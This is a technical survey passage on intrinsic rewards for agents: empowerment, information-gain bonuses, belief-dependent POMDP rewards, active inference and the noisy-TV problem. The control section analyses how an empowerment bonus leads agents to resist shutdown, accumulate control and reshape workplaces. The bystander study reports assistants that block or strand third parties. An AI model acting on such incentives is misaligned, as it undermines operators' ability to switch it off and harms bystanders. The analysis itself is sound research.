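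If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe an early test in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where an agent could step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits in the most central, so it could reach between 11 and 46 cells.

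When results are partly random, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the action sequences whose results differ most from the average. It has to evaluate every sequence, and five actions over ten steps make almost ten million. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) instead tries a random sample of sequences in a deterministic world and counts the different results. For continuous movements, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates the channel as linear with Gaussian noise, which gives a known formula for its capacity.

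Learning agents that work from camera images usually need another shortcut. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, train a decoder, a network that sees the states before and after a sequence of actions and guesses what the actions were. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) writes the resulting bonus for an action $a$ as

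$$b = \log_2 q(a\mid s,s') - \log_2 \omega(a\mid s),$$

where $q$ is the probability the decoder gives to the true action and $\omega$ is the probability with which the agent chose it. With four equally likely actions, the bonus is 2 bits if the decoder is certain and right, 1 bit if it gives the true action a probability of one half, and 0 if it has no idea. On average the estimate can't exceed the true information, so the agent underrates its control wherever the decoder has had little practice.

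### Being able to look

Suppose a robot has four actions, each pointing its camera at a wall of a different colour. It can produce four distinguishable readings, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. With the camera off, every action leads to the same blank reading, so its empowerment is 0. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore switches the camera on. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that an agent's influence adds to its empowerment only to the extent that the agent can observe that influence.

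Even this result depends on the horizon. If the camera switch counts as a fifth action and the robot plans two steps ahead, it can end with any of the four colours or with a blank, whether the camera starts on or off. Both states score $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits, so the robot has no reason to keep the camera on. It gets the bonus for being able to look, whether or not it does.

Without the switch, adding a display of tomorrow's weather forecast, rain or sun with equal probability, raises the entropy of the readings from 2 bits to 3. But someone who knew the robot's actions would still be uncertain about 1 bit. The difference is still 2 bits, so the forecast adds nothing to empowerment. The result of a lottery already drawn is also something the agent can't affect, so an empowerment bonus does nothing to offset the square-root agent's dislike of hearing it early.

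An empowerment reward can even make an agent decline information. Suppose the forecast comes in a sealed envelope. While the envelope is sealed, opening it is a fifth action with a distinct result, and one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. Once it is open, only the four colours are left and empowerment falls to 2 bits. The robot therefore scores higher by leaving the envelope shut, even though opening it carries no penalty and removes no option except opening it later.

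Randomness also adds little empowerment. Suppose a remote control has one button, which scrambles a screen of a million black-and-white pixels. The new picture has a surprisal of a million bits, but the agent can only press or not press, so the button adds at most 1 bit of empowerment. If the screen already shows random static, the button adds no empowerment because pressing it makes no detectable difference.

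### When outside facts count

Some facts that an agent can't influence still affect what its actions achieve. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) calls such a fact a context and shows that knowing it never lowers an agent's average empowerment. Like Good's theorem, this result rules out a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain.

In the tiger problem, whether listening increases empowerment depends on what the agent's final reading includes. If the reading is only "tiger" or "prize", an agent that knows where the tiger is can produce either one, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know has none, because either door gives each reading half the time. Listening therefore raises its empowerment by 1 bit. If the reading also includes which door the agent opened, the two actions have distinguishable results whatever the agent knows, so its empowerment is always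 1 bit. Listening then earns no empowerment bonus, even though knowing where the tiger is still raises the expected task reward by 50.

The usual definition also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so an agent that plans to listen and then open the left door can't change doors after hearing the tiger on the left. A closed-loop version, like the one in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, lets later actions depend on earlier readings, so listening can increase control within the sequence. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop versions to require much more computation and to make little difference in most settings, but the difference is large for an agent that has to listen before it acts.

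Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated the effect of context in 2008 with an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot tilted its head at random every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. After every 200 actions, the experimenters put a book in front of it for the next 100. Depending on how finely they divided the tilts and distances, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without knowledge of the book and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits with that knowledge. They then used simulated evolution to find simple two-state memories that raised the robot's empowerment. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, these memories tended to recover most of the gain, though no one had told the robot about the book. Klyubin and colleagues add that this knowledge would be useless to the robot if the book didn't change the effects of its actions.

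An earlier experiment by the same researchers varied whether an agent could see a box and, separately, whether it could push it. The agent moved on a grid with the box in the middle and planned five steps ahead. When it could both push and see the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When it could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference. When the box was fixed, it lowered the agent's empowerment nearby by blocking its way, and the values were identical whether or not the agent could see the box. Empowerment therefore gives the agent no reason to look at a box it can't move. Salge and colleagues report in their 2014 paper that some sensors reliably disappeared in experiments that evolved an agent's sensors for empowerment with a small penalty for each sensor.

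An agent can also miss facts within its influence. Like the empowerment-seekers in the mazes, it underestimates its control in places it has barely explored and so avoids them, although the same paper points out that investigating them would be better in the long run. In their earlier introduction, Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity that is not designed for exploration, and note that an agent with high empowerment in a barely known environment has nothing to seek.

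So empowerment gives an agent some reason to be able to see what its own actions do, and to learn facts that would make those actions more distinguishable. But it does not ensure that the agent will look, or that it will learn facts about things it cannot influence, and the first condition for a guarantee required both.

### What control costs the task

An empowerment bonus also fails the second condition, that the agent otherwise pursue its original objective. Suppose a robot earns 10 for welding a door shut, and doing so lowers its empowerment by 1 bit at every later step. With 100 steps left and a bonus weight of 0.2, welding now would lose it 20 in bonuses, so it refuses. If the welding has no deadline, the robot waits until the last moment to do it.

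In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top and let an agent push the cart left or right. The agent had no task and chose the push that led to the highest ten-step empowerment. It balanced the pole, because an upright pole can go either way while a fallen one can't be moved. But if someone wanted the pole to fall to the right, the agent would still try to keep it upright.

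Their first reply is that high empowerment is a good starting point for an agent that may be given a goal later, because an upright pole is easy to drop but a fallen one is hard to raise. This is a reasonable defence of empowerment for an agent without a task, but a designer who adds a bonus to an existing reward already has the goal. Their second reply is that a longer horizon can justify a temporary loss of control. A predator chasing prey uses energy and has fewer options for a while, but lives longer because it has eaten. This reply only covers sacrifices that lead to more control later, so it doesn't justify welding the door or shutting down when the operator asks. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and welcome the resulting aversion to it, which makes more sense in a model of an organism than in a machine that people need to be able to switch off.

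If the horizon is too long, however, the bonus no longer distinguishes between states. In the 10-by-10 maze, an agent planning 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from any starting cell, so all cells score $\log_2 100$.

An empowerment bonus also rewards control when the task doesn't need it. Klyubin and colleagues give money and social status as examples of what their measure captures, since both give their holder more options. An ordinary reward-maximiser might acquire such things as a means and stop when the effort outweighs the benefit. With the bonus, every doubling of the number of results the agent can reliably produce adds another bit of empowerment, which the agent is rewarded for at every step. A bonus for information gain at least runs out when there is nothing left to learn. In 2014, Salge and colleagues put empowerment-seeking agents into a block world modelled on Minecraft,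 where the agents rebuilt the terrain to suit their bodies and abilities. The experimenters hoped for this, but a working robot that did the same would be altering its workplace for reasons unrelated to its job.

A designer can limit the damage by calculating empowerment from only some of the agent's sensors. With a location sensor alone, the bonus depends only on where the agent can go, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to observe anything else.

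### Control over other people, and for them

Salge and colleagues describe work by Capdepuy on agents that share an environment. Some situations were like zero-sum games, where one agent could raise its empowerment only by lowering another's, while others left every agent with high empowerment. Other agents can also be a source of noise. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an agent that couldn't predict another agent's behaviour lost empowerment by interacting with it, so it kept its distance.

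Some researchers have therefore proposed rewarding a machine for a person's empowerment instead of its own, because the assistant can then help without knowing what the person wants, by keeping as many results as possible within the person's reach. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how this affects a third party. Each of their simulated worlds was a 5-by-5 grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals, and whenever one of them arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps. The researchers dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment and measured how much information people's actual actions carried about later states. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions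 carried less of this information than they would with an assistant acting at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, and for comparison also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and acted on it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Acting on the user's inferred goal |
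|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, so the harm is hardly unique to empowerment, though it took different forms. Unlike assistants that inferred the user's goal, some empowerment-driven assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there, because freeing it would not have helped the user.

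The figure in the last row is low, at 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If so, the figure might be higher for an assistant that models bystanders differently.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among the 106 layouts where the original reward had disempowered the bystander, this joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the reward the user collected. The joint reward requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

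## How large the bonus must be

Of the bonuses compared so far, expected information gain comes closest to meeting the first condition for a guarantee, but the designer still has to choose its weight. For an expected-utility maximiser, any positive weight is enough, because the bonus only has to break ties. The square-root agent, however, loses 0.207 by learning the result of an even lottery early, and a bonus large enough to offset this loss may still be too small for other signals or odds.

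### A test for any preference curve

Take a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a ticket has won, and let $b$ be the probability the agent gives to yes. Its continuation value $f(b)$ is what its prospects are worth to it when it holds that belief and expects no more news before the outcome. For the square-root agent, $f(b)=\sqrt b$. The entropy of the belief is

$$H(b) = -b\ln b-(1-b)\ln(1-b),$$

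where natural logarithms give the result in nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats, which is also the entropy of an even belief.

A free signal moves the belief from $b$ to some later belief $b'$, and the possible values of $b'$ average to $b$. Suppose the designer pays the agent $\beta$ times the expected fall in entropy. The payment is a fixed amount on top of the agent's value, so it does not pass through the curve $f$. The agent accepts the signal if

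$$E\,f(b') + \beta\big(H(b)-E\,H(b')\big)\;\ge\; f(b).$$

With $g(b)=f(b)-\beta H(b)$, this inequality becomes $E\,g(b')\ge g(b)$. If $g$ is convex, the inequality holds for every signal by Jensen's inequality. If $g$ is not convex, then at some prior $b$ its graph lies above the straight line between two of its points. A signal that moves the belief from $b$ to one of the two endpoints violates the inequality, so the agent refuses it. The agent therefore accepts every free signal at every prior if and only if $f-\beta H$ is convex.

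For a smooth $f$, convexity means that the second derivative is never negative. The second derivative of $-H$ is $1/\big(b(1-b)\big)$, so the condition is

$$\beta \;\ge\; -f''(b)\,b(1-b)\quad\text{for every } b \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, prove a related result for agents that get a payoff in every period from their current belief about a final prize. Such an agent always welcomes news only if the payoff is a convex function of the belief. A further condition restricts how the agent combines payoffs from different periods. This condition matters because some agents may count the best and worst moments more heavily, and in Gul and colleagues' model of such agents, how much an agent wants news depends on what it has already heard. A bonus weight that is large enough after good news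 may then be too small after bad news.

The test also covers only signals about the question itself. In another example from Gul and colleagues, a patient is waiting for the result of a genetic test that works only in people with a certain blood enzyme. If she finds out a week early whether she has the enzyme, she learns nothing yet about her health, so the entropy of her belief about her health doesn't fall and the bonus is zero. An agent with Kreps–Porteus preferences may still care when it finds out about the enzyme. To make sure such an agent accepts the enzyme test, the designer would also have to count the agent's uncertainty about what it will learn.

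### Two smooth curves

The figures in this part and the next are calculations from the condition above, not experimental results.

If $f(b)=2b-b^2$, the second derivative is $-2$ everywhere, and the condition becomes $\beta\ge 2b(1-b)$. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $b=0.5$, so a weight of 0.5 is enough for every free signal at every prior.

A designer who tested this agent only on full disclosure would choose too small a weight. Learning the result of an even lottery early lowers its value from 0.75 to 0.5, and a weight of 0.36 is enough to offset that loss. But a hint that moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.49 or 0.51 lowers the value by 0.0001 and provides only about 0.0002 nats of information, so a weight of 0.5 is needed to offset the loss. With a weight of 0.4, the agent would choose to learn the result but refuse the hint.

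For the square-root agent the condition becomes $\beta\ge(1-b)/(4\sqrt b)$, which grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero. No finite weight secures every free signal. The weight also depends heavily on the kind of signal:

| Chance of winning | Full disclosure | A slight change either way | A slight chance of learning that the ticket lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
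| 0.0001 | 9.7 | 25 | 50 |

The problem arises because the square root is steep near zero. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that resolves late is worth 0.01 to this agent, a hundred times its probability, and almost any news removes that value. The information gain is also small, because an agent that is nearly sure it has lost has little left to learn.

If the agent's chances never fall below 1%, a weight of about 5 is enough. But at that weight, the agent receives a bonus of about 3.5 for resolving any question with two equally likely answers, while winning the prize is worth only 1, so the bonus itself harms performance on the task.

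### Kinks, and the dislike of frequent news

A curve with a kink is worse still. Suppose $f$ has a slope of 1 below $b=0.5$ and a slope of 0.5 above it. A signal moves the belief from 0.5 to $0.5-\delta$ or $0.5+\delta$ with equal probability. Bad news lowers the value by $\delta$ and good news raises it by only $\delta/2$, so the average loss is $\delta/4$. The information gain is about $2\delta^2$, and the required weight is

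$$\beta \;\approx\; \frac{\delta/4}{2\delta^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{8\delta}.$$

That is 1.25 for a change of 0.1 and 12.5 for a change of 0.01. With a smooth curve, the loss and the gain both shrink with the square of $\delta$, so their ratio approaches a constant as signals get weaker. At a kink, the loss shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$, so the agent refuses weak enough signals whatever the weight. With $\beta=10$, it refuses any signal of this kind that moves its belief by less than about 0.0125.

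This kink causes a problem at only one belief. At a prior of 0.6, for example, a weight of about 0.62 is large enough for every free signal. But if the kink moves with the agent's expectations, the agent's current belief is always at the kink.

Economists have studied preferences of that kind. Andries and Haddad (2017), in *Information Aversion*, model an investor who gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, meaning those that are worse than the certain amount she would accept in place of the gamble. With a coefficient $\theta$ for the extra weight, and a prize of 1 that she wins with probability $b$, that certain amount is

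$$\mu(b)=\frac{b}{1+\theta(1-b)}.$$

When news arrives in stages, she applies the same rule at each stage, so each piece of news is a new chance to be disappointed. Andries and Haddad prove that she prefers to learn everything on a single date and doesn't mind which. They also note that a signal that reveals either the whole answer or nothing causes her no loss, however much information it provides on average.

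Entropy is therefore a poor guide to what such an agent dislikes. With $\theta=1$, an even chance of winning is worth one third to her. From that starting point, a signal that reveals the result 1% of the time yields about 0.0069 nats and causes her no loss. A signal that moves her belief to 0.44 or 0.56 yields about the same information, and so earns about the same bonus, but it causes her a loss of about 0.015. She accepts it only if the weight on the bonus is above about 2.2.

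Dividing news into smaller pieces makes the problem worse. If the same information is spread over $n$ equal looks, each look moves the belief by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The total loss then grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, while the total information gain, and so the total bonus, stays about the same. No finite weight on the bonus gets this agent to watch continuously. This fits a result in an early draft of the same paper (Andries and Haddad, 2014), in which investors with no bonus check steadily fluctuating assets only at intervals, even though the information is useful to them.

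Forcing the agent to look also has side effects. In the 2017 version, an investor who has to observe her portfolio too often holds only the safe asset, even though the risky one has a higher expected return. The version published in 2020 adds that overhearing bad news makes such investors look even less often.

A related theory by Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) puts the dislike of news directly into the utility function. Andries and Haddad write that receiving information itself lowers utility in this theory, and that Pagel's (2017) application of it to saving produced plans that were inconsistent over time. An agent with such plans may accept a bonus for looking tomorrow and then refuse to look when the time comes.

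### When looking has a price

Real sensors take time and power, so few looks are strictly free. If looking lowers the task reward by $c$, the agent accepts when

$$E\,f(b')-f(b)+\beta I \;\ge\; c,$$

where $I$ is the expected information gain. For a fact that makes no difference to any later choice, and an agent that has no feelings about timing, the first two terms cancel and the agent looks only if $I\ge c/\beta$. Below that gain it stops observing.

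Suppose each flip of the earlier bent coin, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, and $\beta=1$. The threshold is then 0.05 nats. The expected gain is 0.368 nats on the first flip and 0.146 nats when the agent is 90% sure which way the coin is bent. Once one side leads by two flips, the agent is 98.8% sure and the next flip's expected gain is 0.021 nats, so it stops. Doubling $\beta$ halves the threshold to 0.025 nats, but the agent still stops at the same point, and no finite $\beta$ lowers the threshold to zero.

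A guarantee that assumes observing uses no resources can therefore fail if observing uses even a little battery. The designer can at least calculate in advance what the agent won't learn and decide whether that uncertainty is tolerable.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

The condition carries over to agents that make many decisions in a row. In an ordinary POMDP the reward depends on the state and the action, so its expected value is linear in the belief. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues let the reward depend on the belief itself. They had in mind tasks such as surveillance, where the designer wants the agent to gather information before knowing how it will be used. Their model, the ρ-POMDP, uses a reward $\rho(b,a)$ for taking action $a$ with belief $b$. This reward can be, for example, the belief's negative entropy or its distance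 from the uniform belief.

They prove that if $\rho$ and the final value are both convex in the belief, then the value function is convex at every earlier step. Adding rewards, averaging over possible observations and picking the best action all preserve convexity, so it carries back from the last decision to the first. One more free observation therefore never lowers the expected value for an agent that plans with such a reward. If the agent's own preferences add a concave part to $\rho$, the designer can check whether the entropy term is strong enough to outweigh it, as with $f-\beta H$ above. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (Lauri, Pajarinen and Peters, 2019) extends the convexity result to teams that plan together but can't communicate while they act.

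A reward for the level of certainty at every step adds up over the remaining steps, so the total bonus can be much larger than the per-step weight. With a reward of $-0.1H$ per step and twenty steps to go, the agent gains about 2 per nat for a fact that it learns now and keeps, but only 0.1 per nat for one it learns just before the last step. The effective weight therefore shrinks as the end approaches, and an agent with a concave $f$ may accept a signal early and refuse the same signal later.

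The usual way of solving these problems can also undo the guarantee. Standard solvers work with piecewise-linear functions, so Araya-López and colleagues approximate the negative entropy from below with a set of tangents, and they prove a bound on the error. But the approximate reward is linear between the points where adjacent tangents meet, so a signal that keeps the belief within one linear piece earns no bonus. With tangents at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle piece runs from about 0.27 to 0.73. An agent with $f(b)=2b-b^2$ would refuse every informative signal that keeps its belief inside that range, whatever the bonus's weight. Adding tangents narrows the pieces, but with any finite number of tangents the agent still refuses the weakest signals at any weight, even if the error in value is tiny.

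Some belief-dependent rewards are not convex. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning (Revised version)*, describe a museum monitor that earns a reward of 1 whenever it is sure enough of a visitor's location. Suppose there are two rooms, the required certainty is 90%, and the monitor is already 92% sure. Looking again would carry no penalty, and would raise its certainty to 98% with probability two thirds or lower it to 80% with probability one third. Looking would therefore reduce its expected reward at the next step from 1 to 0.67, so the monitor does not look unless later rewards make up the difference. A certainty target meant to encourage observation can thus give the agent a reason to stop once it reaches the target. Thomas and colleagues built their planning method to handle rewards of any shape, including ones that protect privacy by penalising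 what the agent knows. The method finds good plans for such rewards, but the reward determines whether those plans include looking.

### Does active inference fix the weight at 1?

So far the designer has chosen $\beta$, but a recent claim would fix its value. The claim comes from active inference, a theory originally from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two terms that reduce this quantity. The extrinsic value is the expected log-probability of the agent's observations under a model of what it prefers to observe, and the intrinsic value is the expected information gain. The formula has no separate weight for the information gain, so its weight is fixed at 1.

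Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that this removes the need for tuning. In their version, an agent can pay $c$ to look or can commit to a final action with reward $R$. The expected free energy of each choice is

$$G(\text{look}) = c - I(b) + E\big[\min_a G(a\mid b')\big], \qquad G(\text{commit}) = -E_b[R].$$

Cooper and Velasquez prove that minimising $G$ gives the same behaviour as maximising task reward plus information gain with a weight of 1. The proof reverses the signs, since $-G$ satisfies the usual equation for a planner with that bonus. They extend the result to problems where the agent also moves, as long as neither moving nor looking changes the hidden facts. Both results are correct, but they don't justify the weight of 1, which is already in the formula for $G$. Its justification has to come from the derivation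 of expected free energy, and Cooper and Velasquez cite Millidge and colleagues (2021), who found that simply extending free energy into the future doesn't produce exploration.

#### What the experiments show

Cooper and Velasquez compared three kinds of planner that differ only in how much weight they give to information gain. The table gives the average task reward for some of their tasks. In RockSample, a robot must find out which rocks are worth collecting, and in the inspection task it tests machine parts for faults.

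| Task | No bonus | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 | 5.19 (weight 20) |
| Diagnosis, 4 conditions | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 (weight 100) |
| Bandit, 4 levers | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 (weight 100) |
| Two-state testbed | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.40 (weight 50) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspection, 8 parts | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 (weight 5) |
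| Inspection, 16 parts | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 (weight 5) |

A bonus weight of 1 works well as a default and sometimes helps a great deal. An agent searching for a target on an 8-by-8 grid succeeded 66.5% of the time with that weight and 2.5% of the time without a bonus. But these planners looked only a few steps ahead, and the bonus raised the task reward by making up for that short horizon, which is the blindness described earlier. None of the agents was averse to knowledge, and none of the tests had a price of zero.

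The comparison with larger weights is also a little unfair. In the first four tasks, the competing weights were those that gave the most accurate answers, but the table compares their reward after subtracting the penalty for looking. In the paper's sweep over weights, the weight that maximised reward was 0.5 or 1 in all five tasks for which the paper lists it, so a designer who tuned for reward would have chosen a weight close to 1 anyway. This supports the default but removes much of the contrast with tuned bonuses.

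Cooper and Velasquez's broadest test is less encouraging. They generated 100 random two-state problems and counted a weight of 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5% or 0.5 of the best, whichever margin was larger. The weight was near-optimal in 9% of the problems for agents that planned one step ahead, 22% for two steps and 32% for three. They stress that the share rises with the horizon, but it is still a minority at three steps. They recommend the weight for problems where a wrong answer is at least ten times as bad as a right one is good, yet the share at three steps is no higher for those problems.

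They also derive a minimum weight for looking once before committing. If a report is right with probability $p$, and the rewards for a right and a wrong answer are $R^+$ and $R^-$, an agent with an even belief looks when

$$w \;>\; \frac{c-(p-\tfrac12)(R^+-R^-)}{I}.$$

A negative value means that looking is worthwhile without any bonus. For the two-state testbed, where $p=0.75$, $c=0.1$ and the rewards are 1 and −1, the formula gives about −3.1. Cooper and Velasquez list +0.60, which can't be right, because their agent with a one-step horizon looked once in that testbed without a bonus. The formula gives only the minimum weight needed to make the agent look, so it can't be used to tell when a weight is so large that the agent keeps looking for too long, as happened in the testbed.

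#### Where the weight reappears

Cooper and Velasquez say that the weight is 1 because both terms are in nats, but their task rewards are not in nats. They use raw rewards to avoid the hidden tuning that comes with translating rewards into preferred observations. Choosing the reward's units then has the same effect as choosing a weight.

In the tiger problem with a prize of 100 and a penalty of 60 for listening, opening a door at random is worth 50, while listening first is worth 40 plus a bonus of 0.69 for the information, so the agent doesn't listen. If the same prize is written as 1 and the same penalty as 0.6, opening at random is worth 0.5, while listening first is worth 0.4 plus 0.69, so the agent listens. Only the units have changed. Multiplying all rewards by $k$ has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the bonus's weight by $k$, so a weight of 1 is meaningful only relative to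 the scale of the rewards.

The two-state testbed may illustrate this. Cooper and Velasquez attribute the excessive looking there to the mild penalty for a wrong answer. But a right answer in that task also earns only 1, compared with 10 in the other tasks of this kind, so a weight of 1 is ten times as large relative to the prize. The bandit task has a smaller prize and no penalty, and a weight of 1 worked well there.

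Going back to preferred observations doesn't remove the choice. In the formulas of Da Costa and colleagues, the reward for an observation is its log-probability under the preference model. If a designer encodes a preference for winning over losing as probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, winning is better by $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the difference is 6.9 nats. Resolving a question with two equally likely answers is worth 0.69 nats, which is almost a third of the difference under the milder preference and a tenth under the stronger one. The agent prefers winning in both cases, but the strength of the encoded preference determines how much it will give up for information.

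Whether a weight of 1 is enough for an information-averse agent depends on the same scale. The curve $2b-b^2$ requires a weight of 0.5 if the prize is worth 1, but 50 if the designer writes the prize as 100.

### Changing the curve instead

With the bonus, the agent behaves as if its curve were $f-\beta H$. A designer who can edit the agent's preferences might replace $f$ directly. If the square-root agent used $x$ instead of $\sqrt x$, it would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and any positive bonus weight would be enough, whereas even a weight of 50 was too small with $\sqrt x$.

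Straightening the curve is better than adding a large bonus if the curve is a by-product of how someone built or trained the agent, because it removes a fault that the bonus would only cover up. But the curve may reflect a real preference, as when an assistant acts for a patient who would rather not know about an untreatable diagnosis. In that case, straightening the curve deletes the preference, while a large bonus keeps it but outweighs it. The bonus is hardly more respectful of the preference, since the second condition for a guarantee requires the agent to keep pursuing its original objective.

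A milder change keeps the square-root curve. The designer could add the bonus to the final prize instead of to the agent's value, so that the agent takes the square root of prize and bonus together. The weight required for full disclosure is then about 0.18 at an even chance, 0.15 at a chance of 0.01 and 0.10 at a chance of 0.0001. A slightly longer calculation shows that a weight of 1 is enough for every free signal at every prior. The steepness of the square root near zero, which made the bonus fail before, now helps it, because even a small bonus is worth a lot to an agent that has just learned it lost.

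For an agent with disappointment aversion, changing how information is delivered may be easier than raising the bonus. Andries and Haddad found that complete answers cause such an agent no loss, so a designer can withhold partial information and deliver the full result at once. The agent then accepts the information at any positive bonus weight, but goes without partial information it might have used in the meantime. As a compromise, Andries and Haddad propose alerting investors only after a sharp fall in the market, and they find that this leaves investors better off.

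## Noise that earns the bonus: the noisy-TV problem

Even a well-chosen weight doesn't help if the agent can collect the bonus without learning anything. From the second flip on, the agent rewarded for surprisal preferred the fair coin to the bent one. In a larger world, the same preference can end exploration. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent with a bonus for prediction error may stay forever in front of a television that shows random static.

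### Why the error never falls

Suppose the next observation $y$ varies at random around an average $m$, and the agent's model predicts $\hat y$. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$E\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert m-\hat y\rVert^2 \;+\; E\lVert y-m\rVert^2 .$$

Learning moves $\hat y$ towards $m$, so the first part, which reflects reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, shrinks to zero. The other part reflects irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, which more data doesn't change. In a room where nothing varies, the irreducible part is zero, so the bonus fades as the agent learns the room. In front of static, the picture's randomness makes the irreducible part positive, and the bonus never falls below it.

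At first everything is unfamiliar, and the agent gets a large bonus wherever it goes. Each room it revisits becomes more predictable and yields a smaller bonus. Eventually the other rooms yield less than the television, so the agent goes back to it and stays. All its new data then come from the static, and its model of the other rooms stops improving.

Suppose the television gives a bonus of 0.25 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Watching it forever is worth $0.25/0.01=25$. If the bonus in a new room starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the room yields less than 2 in total, so the agent would have to find a new room at least every eight steps to do better than watching. The agent would also keep watching rather than take a task reward of 10 that ends the episode. With a bonus weight of 0.3, the television would be worth only 7.5 and the agent would finish the task, but the bonus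 for real discoveries would shrink by the same factor.

This agent still technically meets the first condition for a guarantee. Its bonus is positive for every observation it can't predict, so it accepts any informative look that is free. But once it is at the television, looking elsewhere means giving up 0.25 a step, so hardly any other look is free, and the agent can meet the condition without learning anything.

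### From Schmidhuber to the remote control

Bhaskara and Wang trace the problem to Schmidhuber's original 1991 bonus, which doesn't distinguish errors that learning can remove from errors that it can't. His second paper that year was an early attempt to do so by rewarding improvement instead. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, credit the later television version to Burda and colleagues (2018), who studied curiosity bonuses on a large scale with several ways of turning images into features. According to Bhaskara and Wang, bonuses of this kind can still get stuck whichever features they use.

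Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, such as a television that is already on, from action-triggered noise, such as a television the agent controls with a remote. The difference matters for the 2017 method of Pathak and colleagues, which predicts only features that help identify the agent's last action. A screen that flickers whatever the agent does carries no information about that action, so the features can exclude it. But if static appears only after the agent presses a button, the static reveals the action, and the features may include it. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, also expect the method to filter out noise that is independent of the agent's actions but not noise that depends on them.

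### A noise tile in a maze

Knowledge-seeking agents have no task reward, which makes it easier to see what a bonus does by itself. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines them as agents that maximise information gain about their environment, and traces the idea to Storck and colleagues in 1995 and later work by Orseau and colleagues.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two versions. Each agent has a set of possible environments $\nu$ with probabilities $w_\nu$, and predicts with their weighted average $\xi$. At the start of its life, for a given plan of action, the two values are

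$$V_H=-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e),\qquad V_I=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ ranges over the sequences of observations the agent might receive. An entropy-seeking agent maximises $V_H$, its expected surprisal, and an information-seeking agent maximises $V_I$, its expected information gain. The two values are equal when every possible environment is deterministic, because no surprisal would remain once the agent knew the true one.

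Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested such agents with a browser-based program. His standard world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where one cell holds a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 3/4. The agents plan six steps ahead, and a typical experiment averages 50 runs of 200 steps. He compared an information-seeking agent, whose reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its successive beliefs, with two entropy-seeking agents, which value improbable observations using slightly different formulas.

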